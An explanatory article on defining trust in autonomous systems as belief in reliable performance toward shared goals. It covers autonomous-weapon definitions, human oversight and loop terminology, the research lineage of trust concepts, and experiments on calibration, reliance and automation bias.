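# Trust in autonomous systems as reliable performance toward shared goals, and its use in military AI debates

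## What do "trust", "reliability" and "autonomous weapon" mean?

Trust in an autonomous system is the belief that the system will perform reliably, as expected, toward goals it shares with the people who depend on it. An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as an aircraft's autopilot or a drone that finds its own way home. The definition of trust matters most where mistakes are harmful and hard to undo, so it is used in debates about weapons that choose and attack their own targets. Its wording combines a definition from research on how people use automation with later defence writing about teams of soldiers and machines.

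The sentence has four parts. Trust is a belief, so it belongs to a person and can be wrong. "Reliable performance" means that the machine does its job correctly time after time. "As expected" refers to what the person thinks the machine will do, so a machine can do its job well and still surprise someone who expected something else. "Shared goals" excludes a machine that works perfectly at the wrong task. For example, a navigation app may find the fastest route every time but not suit a driver who wants to avoid tolls. Whether a machine can have goals is a hard question, but for now a goal counts as shared if the objective the machine's makers gave it matches what the person depending on it wants.

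Researchers on automation tend to define trust as an attitude rather than a belief, and they use the term only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Using a calculator to add two and two doesn't require trust, because the result is certain.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In a car with a lane-keeping system, a camera finds the painted lines on the road, and a computer turns the wheel a little whenever the car drifts towards one. The driver's trust is an attitude, her sense that the system will keep the car in its lane. Her reliance is an action, letting the system steer. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, and consists of whatever would justify trusting it, such as a good camera and well-tested software, whether or not the driver does trust it.

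A driver's trust in a steering system, her use of it and its reliability often don't match. She may trust the system but steer anyway because she likes driving. At the end of a long night, she may doubt the system but use it because she doubts herself more. The system may also be excellent in a car whose owner has never switched it on. A survey of drivers' trust therefore cannot show how many of them let the car steer, and neither figure would show whether the system deserves their trust. Similarly, if soldiers report in a survey that they trust a new drone, that is good evidence of their attitudes but rather weak evidence that the drone is reliable.

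Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. If the driver trusts the car to steer on a dry motorway with clear lane markings, she may well be right. If she expects it to steer as well when snow covers the markings, she overtrusts it. If she still doesn't believe it can handle the dry motorway after months of seeing it cope, she distrusts it. The corresponding errors in behaviour are misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is refusing automation that would have helped.

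### Reliability and predictability

Reliability is how often a system does a stated task correctly, under stated conditions and with stated users. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines it similarly, as the ability of a system "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". Suppose a lane-keeping system holds its lane on 999 motorway bends out of 1,000. That figure can't be applied to a farm track, and it may not even hold on a motorway for a different driver who does not know what the warning tone means. The memorandum uses a separate term, robustness, for a system's ability to keep up its performance when circumstances vary, including outside the conditions its designers intended. The distinction matters in war because an enemy has good reason to change the conditions.

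Predictability is how well a given person can tell in advance what the system will do. It differs from reliability, and a system can have a lot of one and little of the other. Imagine one lane-keeping system that fails on one bend in a hundred, always a sharp one, and another that fails on one in a thousand, with no pattern drivers can see. The second is ten times as reliable, but a driver may be safer with the first because she can take the wheel before a sharp bend. Predictability also depends on who is predicting. An engineer who knows that the camera misreads faded yellow paint can foresee failures that look random to the driver.

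*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) reproduces NATO's separate definitions of automated and autonomous systems. An automated system follows predetermined rules to a predictable outcome, while an autonomous system pursues goals within set limits by "an optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action". Under the second definition, a system can be very good at its job and still surprise the people using it. For example, a commander might know from tests that a drone destroys a tank on nine flights in ten, but not know which tank it will attack on a given flight.

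### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement, and engaging means using force against them. The directive also governs how the Pentagon tests and approves such weapons.

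The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped the word "human" before "operator". The change is smaller than it looks, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person. In June 2026 the White House gave the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, 90 days to issue another update. As of early December 2026, the department does not seem to have published one.

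Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can open fire without a person approving the particular target, even if it uses no artificial intelligence or other sophisticated technology. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends warships against incoming missiles, belongs to a class of weapon in service since the 1970s. The crew sets the criteria beforehand, and the gun then detects, tracks and fires at targets by itself. It counts as an autonomous weapon even though a sailor can stop it, and the U.S. Department of Defense calls this kind "operator-supervised".

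Users of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, intend it to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The weapon may perform other functions itself, including finding and tracking possible targets and timing the shot, as long as the operator decides what to attack. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator sends against that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to look for any tank of that model is autonomous, even if the two missiles have identical components.

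The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it *can* do, but a semi-autonomous one by what its users *intend* it to do. A weapon that can pick its own targets, but that its users mean to aim only at targets they have picked, therefore appears to fit both definitions. The directive also leaves out some weapons, including mines and cyber weapons, even though a landmine explodes under whoever steps on it without a person choosing that target.

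### Why governments have not settled on one definition

That is one government's definition. Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve from states and international organisations, dating from 2012 to 2020, and these disagree on whether the Phalanx is an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which includes the Phalanx. The Dutch definition of 2017 covers only attacks that no person can stop after launch, which excludes the Phalanx because a sailor can switch it off. China's 2018 list also required that nobody be able to terminate the device, and added that it must learn and expand its abilities beyond human expectations. France required a total absence of human supervision, with no link to the chain of command, and observed that such weapons did not yet exist. Britain's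 definition was stricter still, requiring a system capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction".

Taddeo and Blanchard object to definitions like the British and French ones because a government that adopts one can renounce autonomous weapons while giving up only machines that nobody can build. The objection is strong, but a narrow definition isn't always an attempt to evade the issue. Norway, for example, wanted to exclude highly automatic weapons already in service that work within tight limits of space and time, which is reasonable if the worry is about machines that roam. Some of these positions are old, and governments may have changed them since.

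States argue over the definition of an autonomous weapon mainly in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems, a UN body that meets under a 1980 arms-control treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, October 2025) still listed the definition among the main points of disagreement. One objection to the word "lethal" in the 2025 talks was that lethality is an effect of a weapon rather than a characteristic of it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The chair kept the word but added that using a weapon without killing anyone does not exclude it from the description.

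The GGE on LAWS's draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still qualifies if a person has set the parameters of its targets beforehand. Without that clause, a government could have argued that almost no weapon qualifies, since people always specify something about a weapon's targets in advance.

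On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus, as its chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. The report's description is similar to the draft's. An AFP story in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), reported that 128 countries backed the text and presented it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The agreed description is an advance on the twelve rival ones, but it is not yet a binding definition. Turkey joined the consensus but stated on the United Nations record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings. The argument also continued inside the United States, where Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called in July 2026 for an update to the Pentagon's terms.

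### In, on and out of the loop

Much of the public debate uses simpler terms, which describe a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking.

With a person *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what that person has chosen. For example, a pilot selects one enemy aircraft and launches a "fire and forget" missile, which homes in on it without further help. The pilot may have no way of calling the missile back, but is in the loop because he or she chose the target. Under the directive, the missile is semi-autonomous.

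With a person *on* the loop, the weapon chooses and attacks targets while someone watches and can step in. The Phalanx works this way when it fires automatically, because a missile closing on a ship leaves too little time for a sailor to approve each shot. The sailor's supervision is less useful when there is less time to step in.

A person *out of* the loop can neither choose the particular target nor stop the attack. In 2026 a Ukrainian drone-maker described a weapon that works this way. The crew launches the drone towards an area, and it attacks whatever it finds there. The crew has no radio link to it and receives no video. In June that year a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that such drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, though nobody has yet proved it.

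These phrases only roughly match the directive, whose term "autonomous weapon" covers both the supervised gun and the drone that nobody can recall. American policy also does not require a human in the loop, though people commonly suppose it does. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in the Defense Department's policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*).

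Human oversight matters most for trust. It is a person's ability to watch a system while it acts and to stop or correct it in time. The sailor who sees the Phalanx turn towards a friendly aircraft has a chance to shut it down. Once the drone has flown off without a link, nobody can correct an error, and the people who launched it can rely only on their earlier belief that it will do what they want.

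## Where does the definition come from, and what does each part of it say?

The definition began as an account of trust between people. In the 1980s, psychologists and sociologists listed what a person looks for in a spouse or a doctor. Automation researchers applied those lists to machines, and military writers later described machines as teammates. Most of the original ideas survived, but the wording about goals changed considerably.

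### From couples and colleagues to machines

In 1985 the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna described how trust develops in close relationships. Early on, people trust a partner whose behaviour they can predict. Later they trust the partner's dependability, which they infer from consistent behaviour, and eventually they have faith, a general judgement that they can rely on this person. In 1983 the sociologist Bernard Barber had divided trust into three expectations. People expect the world to carry on much as before, others to be competent in their roles, and some of those others to put a client's interests above their own. A patient may be sure that a surgeon operates well and still wonder whether she recommended the operation for the fee.

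Bonnie Muir, who studied people running simulated industrial plants, combined the two accounts into a model of trust in machines. The stages may come in a different order with machines. *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by Lewis, Sycara and Walker, reports that early work on automation suggested faith predicts trust in a machine better at the start than later on. That makes some sense, because a new operator has no record of the machine's performance and can only assume that its designers were competent. But when researchers repeated the experiment with undergraduates, dependability was the best predictor throughout, so the order is still uncertain.

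The most widely used definition of trust comes from research on management. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define it as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another". The trusting party expects the other to do something important to it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other.

In their model, a person's trustworthiness depends on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular area, benevolence is wanting to help the other person for reasons besides profit, and integrity is keeping to principles the other person accepts. They give the example of an employee looking for a mentor. If the employee admitted a mistake, a skilled and honest manager with no attachment to the employee might use that information in whatever way helped the company most. A kind manager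 who doesn't understand the company could accidentally damage the employee's career.

Mayer and colleagues also explain why trust requires more than predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, his predictability makes them unwilling to bring it. The words "as expected" are therefore not enough to define trust, since people can confidently expect harm. In the definition of trust in autonomous systems, the phrase about shared goals has to exclude such cases.

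They wrote their definition without machines in mind. It covers only a party that the trusting person sees as acting "with volition", so anyone who applies it to an autopilot must either treat the autopilot as having a will or drop that condition.

### Why Lee and See call trust an attitude

The standard definition in research on automation comes from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, as long as it acts in the world on that individual's behalf.

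Earlier authors had used the word "trust" for beliefs, attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Lee and See distinguished these using the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein's general model of human action, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

Suppose a ship's officer believes that her automatic navigation system has held its course on every voyage so far. She feels comfortable with it, which is an attitude. She then intends to leave it on overnight, and the behaviour is leaving it on. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. For instance, the captain may order her to steer by hand. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, and others for whom switching it on would take more effort than it saved.

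These breaks are why they don't define trust as an intention or a behaviour. If handing over a task were itself trust, a researcher who saw an exhausted operator hand one over would have to record trust, even if the cause was workload. Placing trust earlier in the chain lets researchers ask how much of people's reliance it explains.

Trust is also more than a belief under this definition, because an attitude includes feeling. Two officers might accept the same estimate of a system's failure rate, but only one of them might feel comfortable with the system.

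Mayer's "willingness to be vulnerable" makes trust an intention, which comes one step after an attitude. The difference can change whether someone counts as trusting a system. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) describes a driver who says she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour and then stays on her usual road. She trusts the system if trust is an attitude, but not if it is an intention.

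Wisniewski and her co-authors, who work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, combine the two definitions into one model. A person decides whether to use a system by weighing how trustworthy it seems against the risks of doing without it. Someone can therefore judge a system accurately and still make a poor decision about using it. In one of their examples, an outdated navigation system suggests a detour that other drivers may already have clogged, while the motorway would get the driver to work slightly early. She may judge the system quite accurately and still take the detour because she underrates her own sense of the traffic.

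Defining trust as a belief in reliable performance places it one link earlier, at the start of the chain. The closest source seems to be a definition that Lewis and colleagues call relatively well accepted, which describes trust as "an attitude which includes the belief that the collaborator will perform as expected". It adds that people can rely on the collaborator to achieve the "design goals", within the limits of what its designers intended. Keeping the belief but dropping the attitude gives something close to the shorthand. Dropping the attitude matters in practice, because an army that thinks of trust as a belief may expect a briefing on test results to produce it, and may then be puzzled when soldiers who accept every figure still don't use the machine.

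### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See identify three kinds of information a person needs to trust a machine sensibly. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable, predictable and capable it has been. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that.

Suppose a robot searches for buried landmines. A soldier who hears that it found 98 of 100 mines in trials has information about its performance. If she learns that it detects metal, she knows something about its process and can infer that it will probably miss a mine made almost entirely of plastic, despite its record. If she learns that its makers designed it to clear farmland slowly, she knows its purpose and may hesitate to use it to open a road under fire.

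Lee and See matched these categories to the older lists.

| | What it does | How it does it | Why it does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber | Technical competence | Persistence | Responsibility for another's interests |
| Rempel, Holmes and Zanna | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
| Mayer and colleagues | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
| Lee and See | Performance | Process | Purpose |

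The fit is imperfect. A robot has no benevolence, so the designers' intentions have to stand in for it. Predictability is also hard to place, because Lee and See list it under performance in their text but under process when they classify a 1967 study.

People also reason from one kind of information to another. A long record of success suggests a sound mechanism, and knowing the mechanism helps in guessing how the machine will perform somewhere new. Trust based on several kinds of information tends to be less likely to collapse quickly than trust based on one. If the robot misses two mines in a morning, a soldier who knows only the figure of 98 in 100 may give up on it. A soldier who knows about the metal detector can see that both mines were plastic and keep using the robot where the mines are steel.

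Lee and See add that trust based on understanding an agent's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. They support this by citing Rempel's work on close relationships, so they are applying it to machines by analogy.

"Belief in reliable performance" keeps the information about performance and drops most of the rest. It leaves out process, because a person can expect good results from a track record without knowing how the machine gets them. The phrase "shared goals" keeps part of purpose, since a machine built for a different job doesn't serve the user's goal. But the goals only have to match, and the user need not know why its makers built the machine or whether they had her interests in mind.

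This narrowing is reasonable because the shorthand keeps the basis of trust with the best evidence, which is performance. Lewis and colleagues found that the evidence for any other basis was mostly limited to correlations between people's questionnaire answers and their use of automation. Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) recount in *IMPACTS* that researchers who modelled trust in robots also found that it depended more on a robot's performance than on attributes such as its appearance.

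However, that evidence is about what affects people's trust, and information that affects trust may not be enough to justify it. The figure of 98 in 100 will certainly impress the soldier, but she can't learn anything about plastic mines from it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Even someone with all the right information can trust a machine too much or too little. Lee and See show this on a graph, with the machine's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, where trust matches capability.

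*Resolution*, another way of comparing trust with capability besides calibration, is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If one robot finds 98 mines in 100 and another finds 70, a soldier who trusts them almost equally has poor resolution.

*Specificity* is how closely her trust follows the particular function and moment. She might trust the robot's detector but not its route-planning software, which is functional specificity. If her trust falls when the robot rolls onto ground full of scrap metal and recovers when it leaves, that is temporal specificity. Without temporal specificity, she could be right about the robot on average but wrong in most of the places where she uses it. A survey that asks soldiers how much they trust "the robot" can't measure either kind of specificity.

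Lee and See expected that better calibration, resolution and specificity would reduce both misuse and disuse. John Lee revised this view in a 2021 paper with Erin Chiou, an engineering researcher at Arizona State University. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) draws heavily on Lee and Chiou's argument, including their conclusion that calibrated trust is not enough to improve performance.

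One reason is that calibration doesn't matter when the person and the machine succeed and fail on the same cases. If both miss the plastic mines, it makes no difference whose judgement the person follows. Another is that relying on an inferior machine can be sensible if it frees the person for something more important. A soldier who could find more mines than the robot might still let it search the verge while she watches for snipers.

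Chiou and John Lee concluded that designers should support a continuing process rather than treat calibration as the goal. In this process, the automation adapts to the person and the situation, which Chiou and Lee call responsivity, and people can influence the automation in turn. In their view, trust develops through repeated interactions, and a single measurement of it can be misleading.

### How one person's goals became shared goals

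Lewis and colleagues quote an older wording that refers to "design goals", meaning the designer's goals. Lee and See wrote of an individual's goals, meaning those of the person who trusts the system. Writing on human-machine teams, much of it for armed forces, introduced the idea of shared goals.

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines the Pentagon's plan to use intelligent machines as partners to soldiers as well as tools. It defines trust as a person's "confidence in the reliability of the system's conclusions" and in its ability to perform specified tasks and accomplish defined goals. This definition is close to the shorthand, but it leaves open who defines the goals. It also drops uncertainty and vulnerability, although the paper discusses the dangers of military settings at length.

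Konaev and her co-authors also noticed a shift in the research. Few American military programmes on AI or autonomy studied trust directly. Most tried to "build trust into the system" through features such as explainability and robustness. Konaev's team warns that engineering alone may not lead soldiers to trust the machines they use.

Ming Hou and Geoffrey Ho of Canada's defence research agency and David Dunwoody of the country's air force listed seven qualities that a machine needs to earn trust as part of a team "achieving common goals". The qualities are intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security, and their initials give the model its name, IMPACTS. Intention requires the machine to recognise what its human partner is trying to achieve, and the partner to understand that the machine's purpose is to help.

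Hou and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which the automation worked against what the pilots were trying to do. The example also shows a weakness in the idea of common goals. Boeing's engineers and the pilots both wanted the aircraft to stay in the air, but this shared goal did not prevent the crashes, because the software pushed the nose down when a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

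The Canadian team used the model to design a decision aid for attacking targets that appear or move during an operation. Experts who tried the aid in a large exercise, while controlling several uncrewed vehicles, gave it good reviews. The reviews are encouraging for the aid, but opinions of one product can't show that trust depends on all seven qualities.

The National Academies committee was more sceptical of the word "shared". It began from Lee and See's definition and observed that most research on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal. The committee thought goals can diverge when a situation changes fast and an enemy is trying to disrupt it. A squadron's aims may conflict with those of other units as new information comes in, and protecting civilians may conflict with completing the mission. A soldier might also lose trust in a machine that is performing well, because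 it acts on a wider range of information than she can see and so appears to be working against her. The committee wanted researchers to study how teams adapt, negotiate and align their goals, whereas Lee and See treated the trusting person's goals as fixed and judged the machine against them.

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for a NATO meeting, Chiou and Jessica Lee, also of Arizona State, describe a test of responsivity they are developing. One of its five criteria, prioritization, requires the machine to put shared goals ahead of those of the person working with it when the two conflict. Their example of a shared goal is the commander's goal.

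A drone that leaves a pinned-down squad to follow a convoy, because the commander cares more about the convoy, meets the shared-goals criterion. By Lee and See's definition, the squad leader would have little reason to trust it, since it isn't helping to achieve her goals, but the commander might have good reason to. "Shared" has come to mean something like "set by the organisation", so the person closest to the machine may not share the goal.

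The criteria are preliminary. Chiou and Jessica Lee's team grouped 15 known problems under the five headings and began checking them against earlier research, selecting 315 of 2,981 articles for a full reading. They had not yet tried the test on people. They also treat a goal as something a machine can act on, and leave aside whether a machine can share one in any fuller sense.

### Trust as a contract

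In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) avoid some of this trouble by replacing goals with contracts. A contract here is any explicit or implicit expectation about how a system will behave, such as that it will give correct answers or protect private data. A system is trustworthy *to* a contract if it is capable of meeting it. A person trusts the system to that contract if she thinks it is capable of this and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. As in Lee and See's definition, trust requires that she see some risk.

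In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, the lawyer Tim McFarland applies the model to military systems. McFarland's examples of contracts are steering a munition to its destination, and classifying a possible target as military or civilian with a clear explanation of the reasoning. An officer could reasonably trust a system to fulfil the first contract but not the second, and asking whether she trusts "the weapon" would hide this difference.

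The contract also changes what users need to know about reliability. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that does no better than a coin toss overall, but whose errors follow a pattern. A user who learns the pattern can tell when to believe the model, just as the driver whose lane-keeping system fails only on sharp bends can tell when to rely on it. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct depends less on its overall score than on knowing what separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

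Their main addition is the idea of *warranted* trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because its screens look professional. The program may well be good, since a company that can afford professional screens can often afford good engineers. But if someone secretly made its diagnoses worse, the screens would look the same and she would trust it just as much. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the program's diagnoses are always right.

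Researchers could test how much of people's trust in a system is warranted by measuring that trust, changing how well the system actually works, and measuring trust again. They might handicap the system, for instance, or replace it with one that is always right. The more trust changes in response, the more of it was warranted.

Under Jacovi and colleagues' causal definition, trust can be calibrated without being warranted, though people often treat the two terms as synonyms. McFarland describes warranted trust as trust that corresponds to the system's trustworthiness, and Jacovi and colleagues themselves note that others call it calibrated. If a persuasive salesman gives an officer confidence in a target classifier, and that confidence happens to match the classifier's accuracy, her trust is calibrated but unwarranted. If a software update then makes the classifier worse, nothing in the source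 of her trust will lead her to lower it. When a system's software or surroundings change often, a match at one moment is therefore fairly weak evidence that trust will stay calibrated.

Warranted trust can come from two sources. It is *intrinsic* when the user understands the system's actual reasoning and finds that it matches her idea of good reasoning, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. A simple explanation isn't enough if the user doesn't know what good reasoning about the subject looks like. Warranted trust is *extrinsic* when it comes from the system's results, as with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses.

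Jacovi and colleagues describe extrinsic trust as essentially trust in the evaluation. Test cases have to resemble those the system will face later, and the score has to measure what the contract covers. Ideally, only a system that can fulfill the contract could pass. The mine-clearing robot's score of 98 out of 100 would warrant a soldier's trust on a road with the same types of mines and similar ground as in the trial. If every mine in the trial was steel, the score would not warrant trust in the robot's ability to find plastic ones.

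## Do people in experiments trust machines as much as their reliability warrants?

Often they don't. In some experiments people reject a machine that performs better than they do, and in others they follow a robot whose advice is random. Judging whether someone relies on a machine too much or too little requires a standard, which a short calculation can provide.

### How much reliance a track record justifies

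Suppose an operator does a task correctly by hand 80% of the time. She can also give it to a machine, which she has watched succeed 18 times in 20. She knew nothing about the machine before she saw it work, so she considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. With this prior, the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of attempts plus two. This gives 19/22, or 86%, so she should use the machine.

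If the machine then fails once, the estimate drops to 19/23, or 83%, and she should still use it. A second failure lowers the estimate to 19/24, or 79%, and she should switch to manual.

If she had seen 180 successes in 200 attempts, the same two failures would have lowered her estimate only from 90% to 89%. How far a failure should reduce her reliance therefore depends on how much she has already seen. The order of the results makes no difference, since the formula only counts them. Two more successes would bring her actual estimate back above 80%, but an operator who has switched to manual may never see them.

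The calculation assumes that the machine's reliability is constant and that its mistakes are as harmful as hers. If a failure may mean that a part has broken, she is right to give recent results more weight. Even with 18 successes in 20 attempts, there is also nearly a one in five chance that the machine's true success rate is below 80%.

### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

Much of what researchers know about how trust changes comes from experiments with a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Participants could run its equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers, and the experimenters introduced faults. Participants rated their trust in the automation, and the experimenters measured their reliance on it by recording how much they used it.

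Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, ran two experiments with engineering students. The students' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't affect the plant's performance. An operator who cared only about output would ignore such a harmless fault, though it might be reasonable to treat it as a warning of a harmful one. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components. Students used the automation they trusted and took over when they distrusted it. They also checked trusted automation less, so they were less likely to notice if it stopped deserving their trust.

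Neville Moray also supervised the doctoral thesis of John Lee (1992), *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which reports four more experiments on a simulated plant. After a fault, trust fell over several trials rather than all at once. Lee and See explain that a simple equation describes the pattern:

dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

Here T is the operator's trust, T* is the level it is moving towards, and τ is a time constant that determines how quickly it moves. Trust changes fastest at first and slows as the gap closes. For example, if trust starts at 80 out of 100, T* is 40, and half the remaining gap closes on each trial, trust falls to 60, then 50, then 45. The operator in the worked example, by contrast, revises her estimate fully after each result. Someone whose trust lags will overtrust a machine that has just got worse and distrust one that an engineer has just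 repaired.

After a temporary fault, trust falls and then gradually rises again, but with a lasting fault it keeps falling until operators understand the problem and learn to work around it. In one of Lee and Moray's experiments, trust did not fully recover even when the automation's reliability improved. Lee and See suggest this may be because operators who had taken over a pump could no longer see how well the automatic controller would have run it. A machine that highlights possible targets on a screen doesn't have this problem, because a person can ignore its suggestions and still see whether they are right.

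Early experience also has a lasting effect. Lee and See report that people trust and use automation less if it starts out unreliable and improves than if it starts out reliable and gets worse. In the worked example, by contrast, the order of results makes no difference. Soldiers who first encounter a poor early version of a new weapon could therefore still distrust a much better later version.

### Self-confidence and attention

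An operator's decision also depends on how well she thinks she can do the task herself. In the worked example she knows that her own success rate is 80%, but real operators have to estimate theirs. In the plant experiments, people tended to use the automatic controller when they trusted it highly and had little confidence in their own control, and to work by hand in the opposite case. Lee's model combined trust and self-confidence with each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control. It explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much people used each controller. Because the model includes personal leanings, these figures don't show how much trust explains by itself.

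People can therefore rely on a machine too much or too little because they misjudge their own ability, even when they judge the machine accurately. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation copied each person's behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did, yet people were more confident in themselves. In another experiment, errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. This could be sensible, since a driver who knows the streets has a better alternative to the machine.

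Participants who had several other tasks to do while monitoring highly reliable automation often missed its failures, while those who only had to monitor it detected almost all of them. Researchers got the same result with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. Giving people ten minutes of manual control partway through the experiment substantially improved their detection of later failures.

An operator can miss some failures without overtrusting the machine. Moray argued that if failures are rare and checking takes time from other work, the best policy is to check only occasionally and accept that some failures will get through. Whether an operator checks too little then depends on how serious a missed failure would be, so someone supervising a pasteuriser can reasonably go longer between checks than someone supervising a gun.

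### What the meta-analyses found

In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2011), Peter Hancock and colleagues pooled the results of 10 correlational studies and 11 experiments. The average correlation between trust and the factors studied was 0.26, which is fairly weak. The average experimental effect was 0.71 standard deviations, which means that a typical person in the higher-trust group trusts the robot more than about three quarters of the lower-trust group do. The robot's performance had the strongest association with trust, the surroundings had a moderate one, and there was little evidence that characteristics of the person mattered.

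Alexandra Kaplan and colleagues pooled 65 articles in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence: Meta-Analytic Findings* (2021). They found that characteristics of the person, the AI and the situation all predicted trust. The AI's reliability was a significant predictor, but so was its resemblance to a human, which may have nothing to do with how well it works.

These results show that people's trust tends to rise with a machine's reliability, but not that it rises to the right level. If one group of soldiers saw a drone succeed on 60% of its flights and another saw it succeed on 90%, the second group might trust it much more. That would be a large effect, even if both groups trusted the drone too much.

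### Trusting a machine and taking its advice

Several experiments have found that people's statements about trust poorly predict what they do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reviews some of them. In one, people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, and their stated trust differed substantially from their use of its answers, which the researchers called the "trust reliance paradox". In another, participants judged whether a photograph contained a camouflaged soldier, and they preferred their own judgement to that of a decision aid that was more accurate than they were. In a third, people lost more trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake than in a person who made the same mistake.

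Love and colleagues measured only reliance. They showed 89 people, about half of them first-year university students and the rest recruited online, a display of blue and orange dots and asked what proportion was each colour. A machine then gave its estimate, and participants could revise theirs. The usual measure in such experiments is the *weight of advice*, which is how much of the distance to the machine's answer a person moves. Someone who first guesses 40%, is told 60% and settles on 46% has moved 6 points out of 20, a weight of 0.3. That is about the average in earlier studies, many of which used human advisers.

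Most participants averaged their own estimate with the machine's, however far apart the two were. Some gave distant recommendations more weight, apparently because they doubted themselves, and others gave them less. Averaging works reasonably well when both estimates are real attempts at the answer, but badly when a very distant recommendation means that the machine has broken down, because the person still moves the same share of the way towards it.

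### Identifying aircraft and choosing drone targets

Two research teams have tested how far members of the public follow a machine's advice in simulated military decisions. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

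Horowitz and Kahn looked for *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on automation more than its reliability justifies. They expected people who knew a little about AI to be the most prone to it. They measured background in AI with an index that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. As the index rose from its lowest level, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice rose from 20% to 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest level. The final drop depends on relatively few people, because three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

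These figures measure reliance and count switches to right and wrong answers alike, so they can't show by themselves who relied too much. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, and guessing would have given about 50%. Someone who is almost guessing has little to lose by following an adviser that has reportedly undergone extensive testing.

Horowitz and Kahn measured trust separately, using seven statements about AI in general, for example that it is sinister, exciting or more accurate than humans. People with below-average trust took little notice of whether the algorithm had completed its testing. Those with above-average trust switched substantially more often when testing was complete. This suggests that an army may gain little from sharing test results with soldiers who distrust AI in general.

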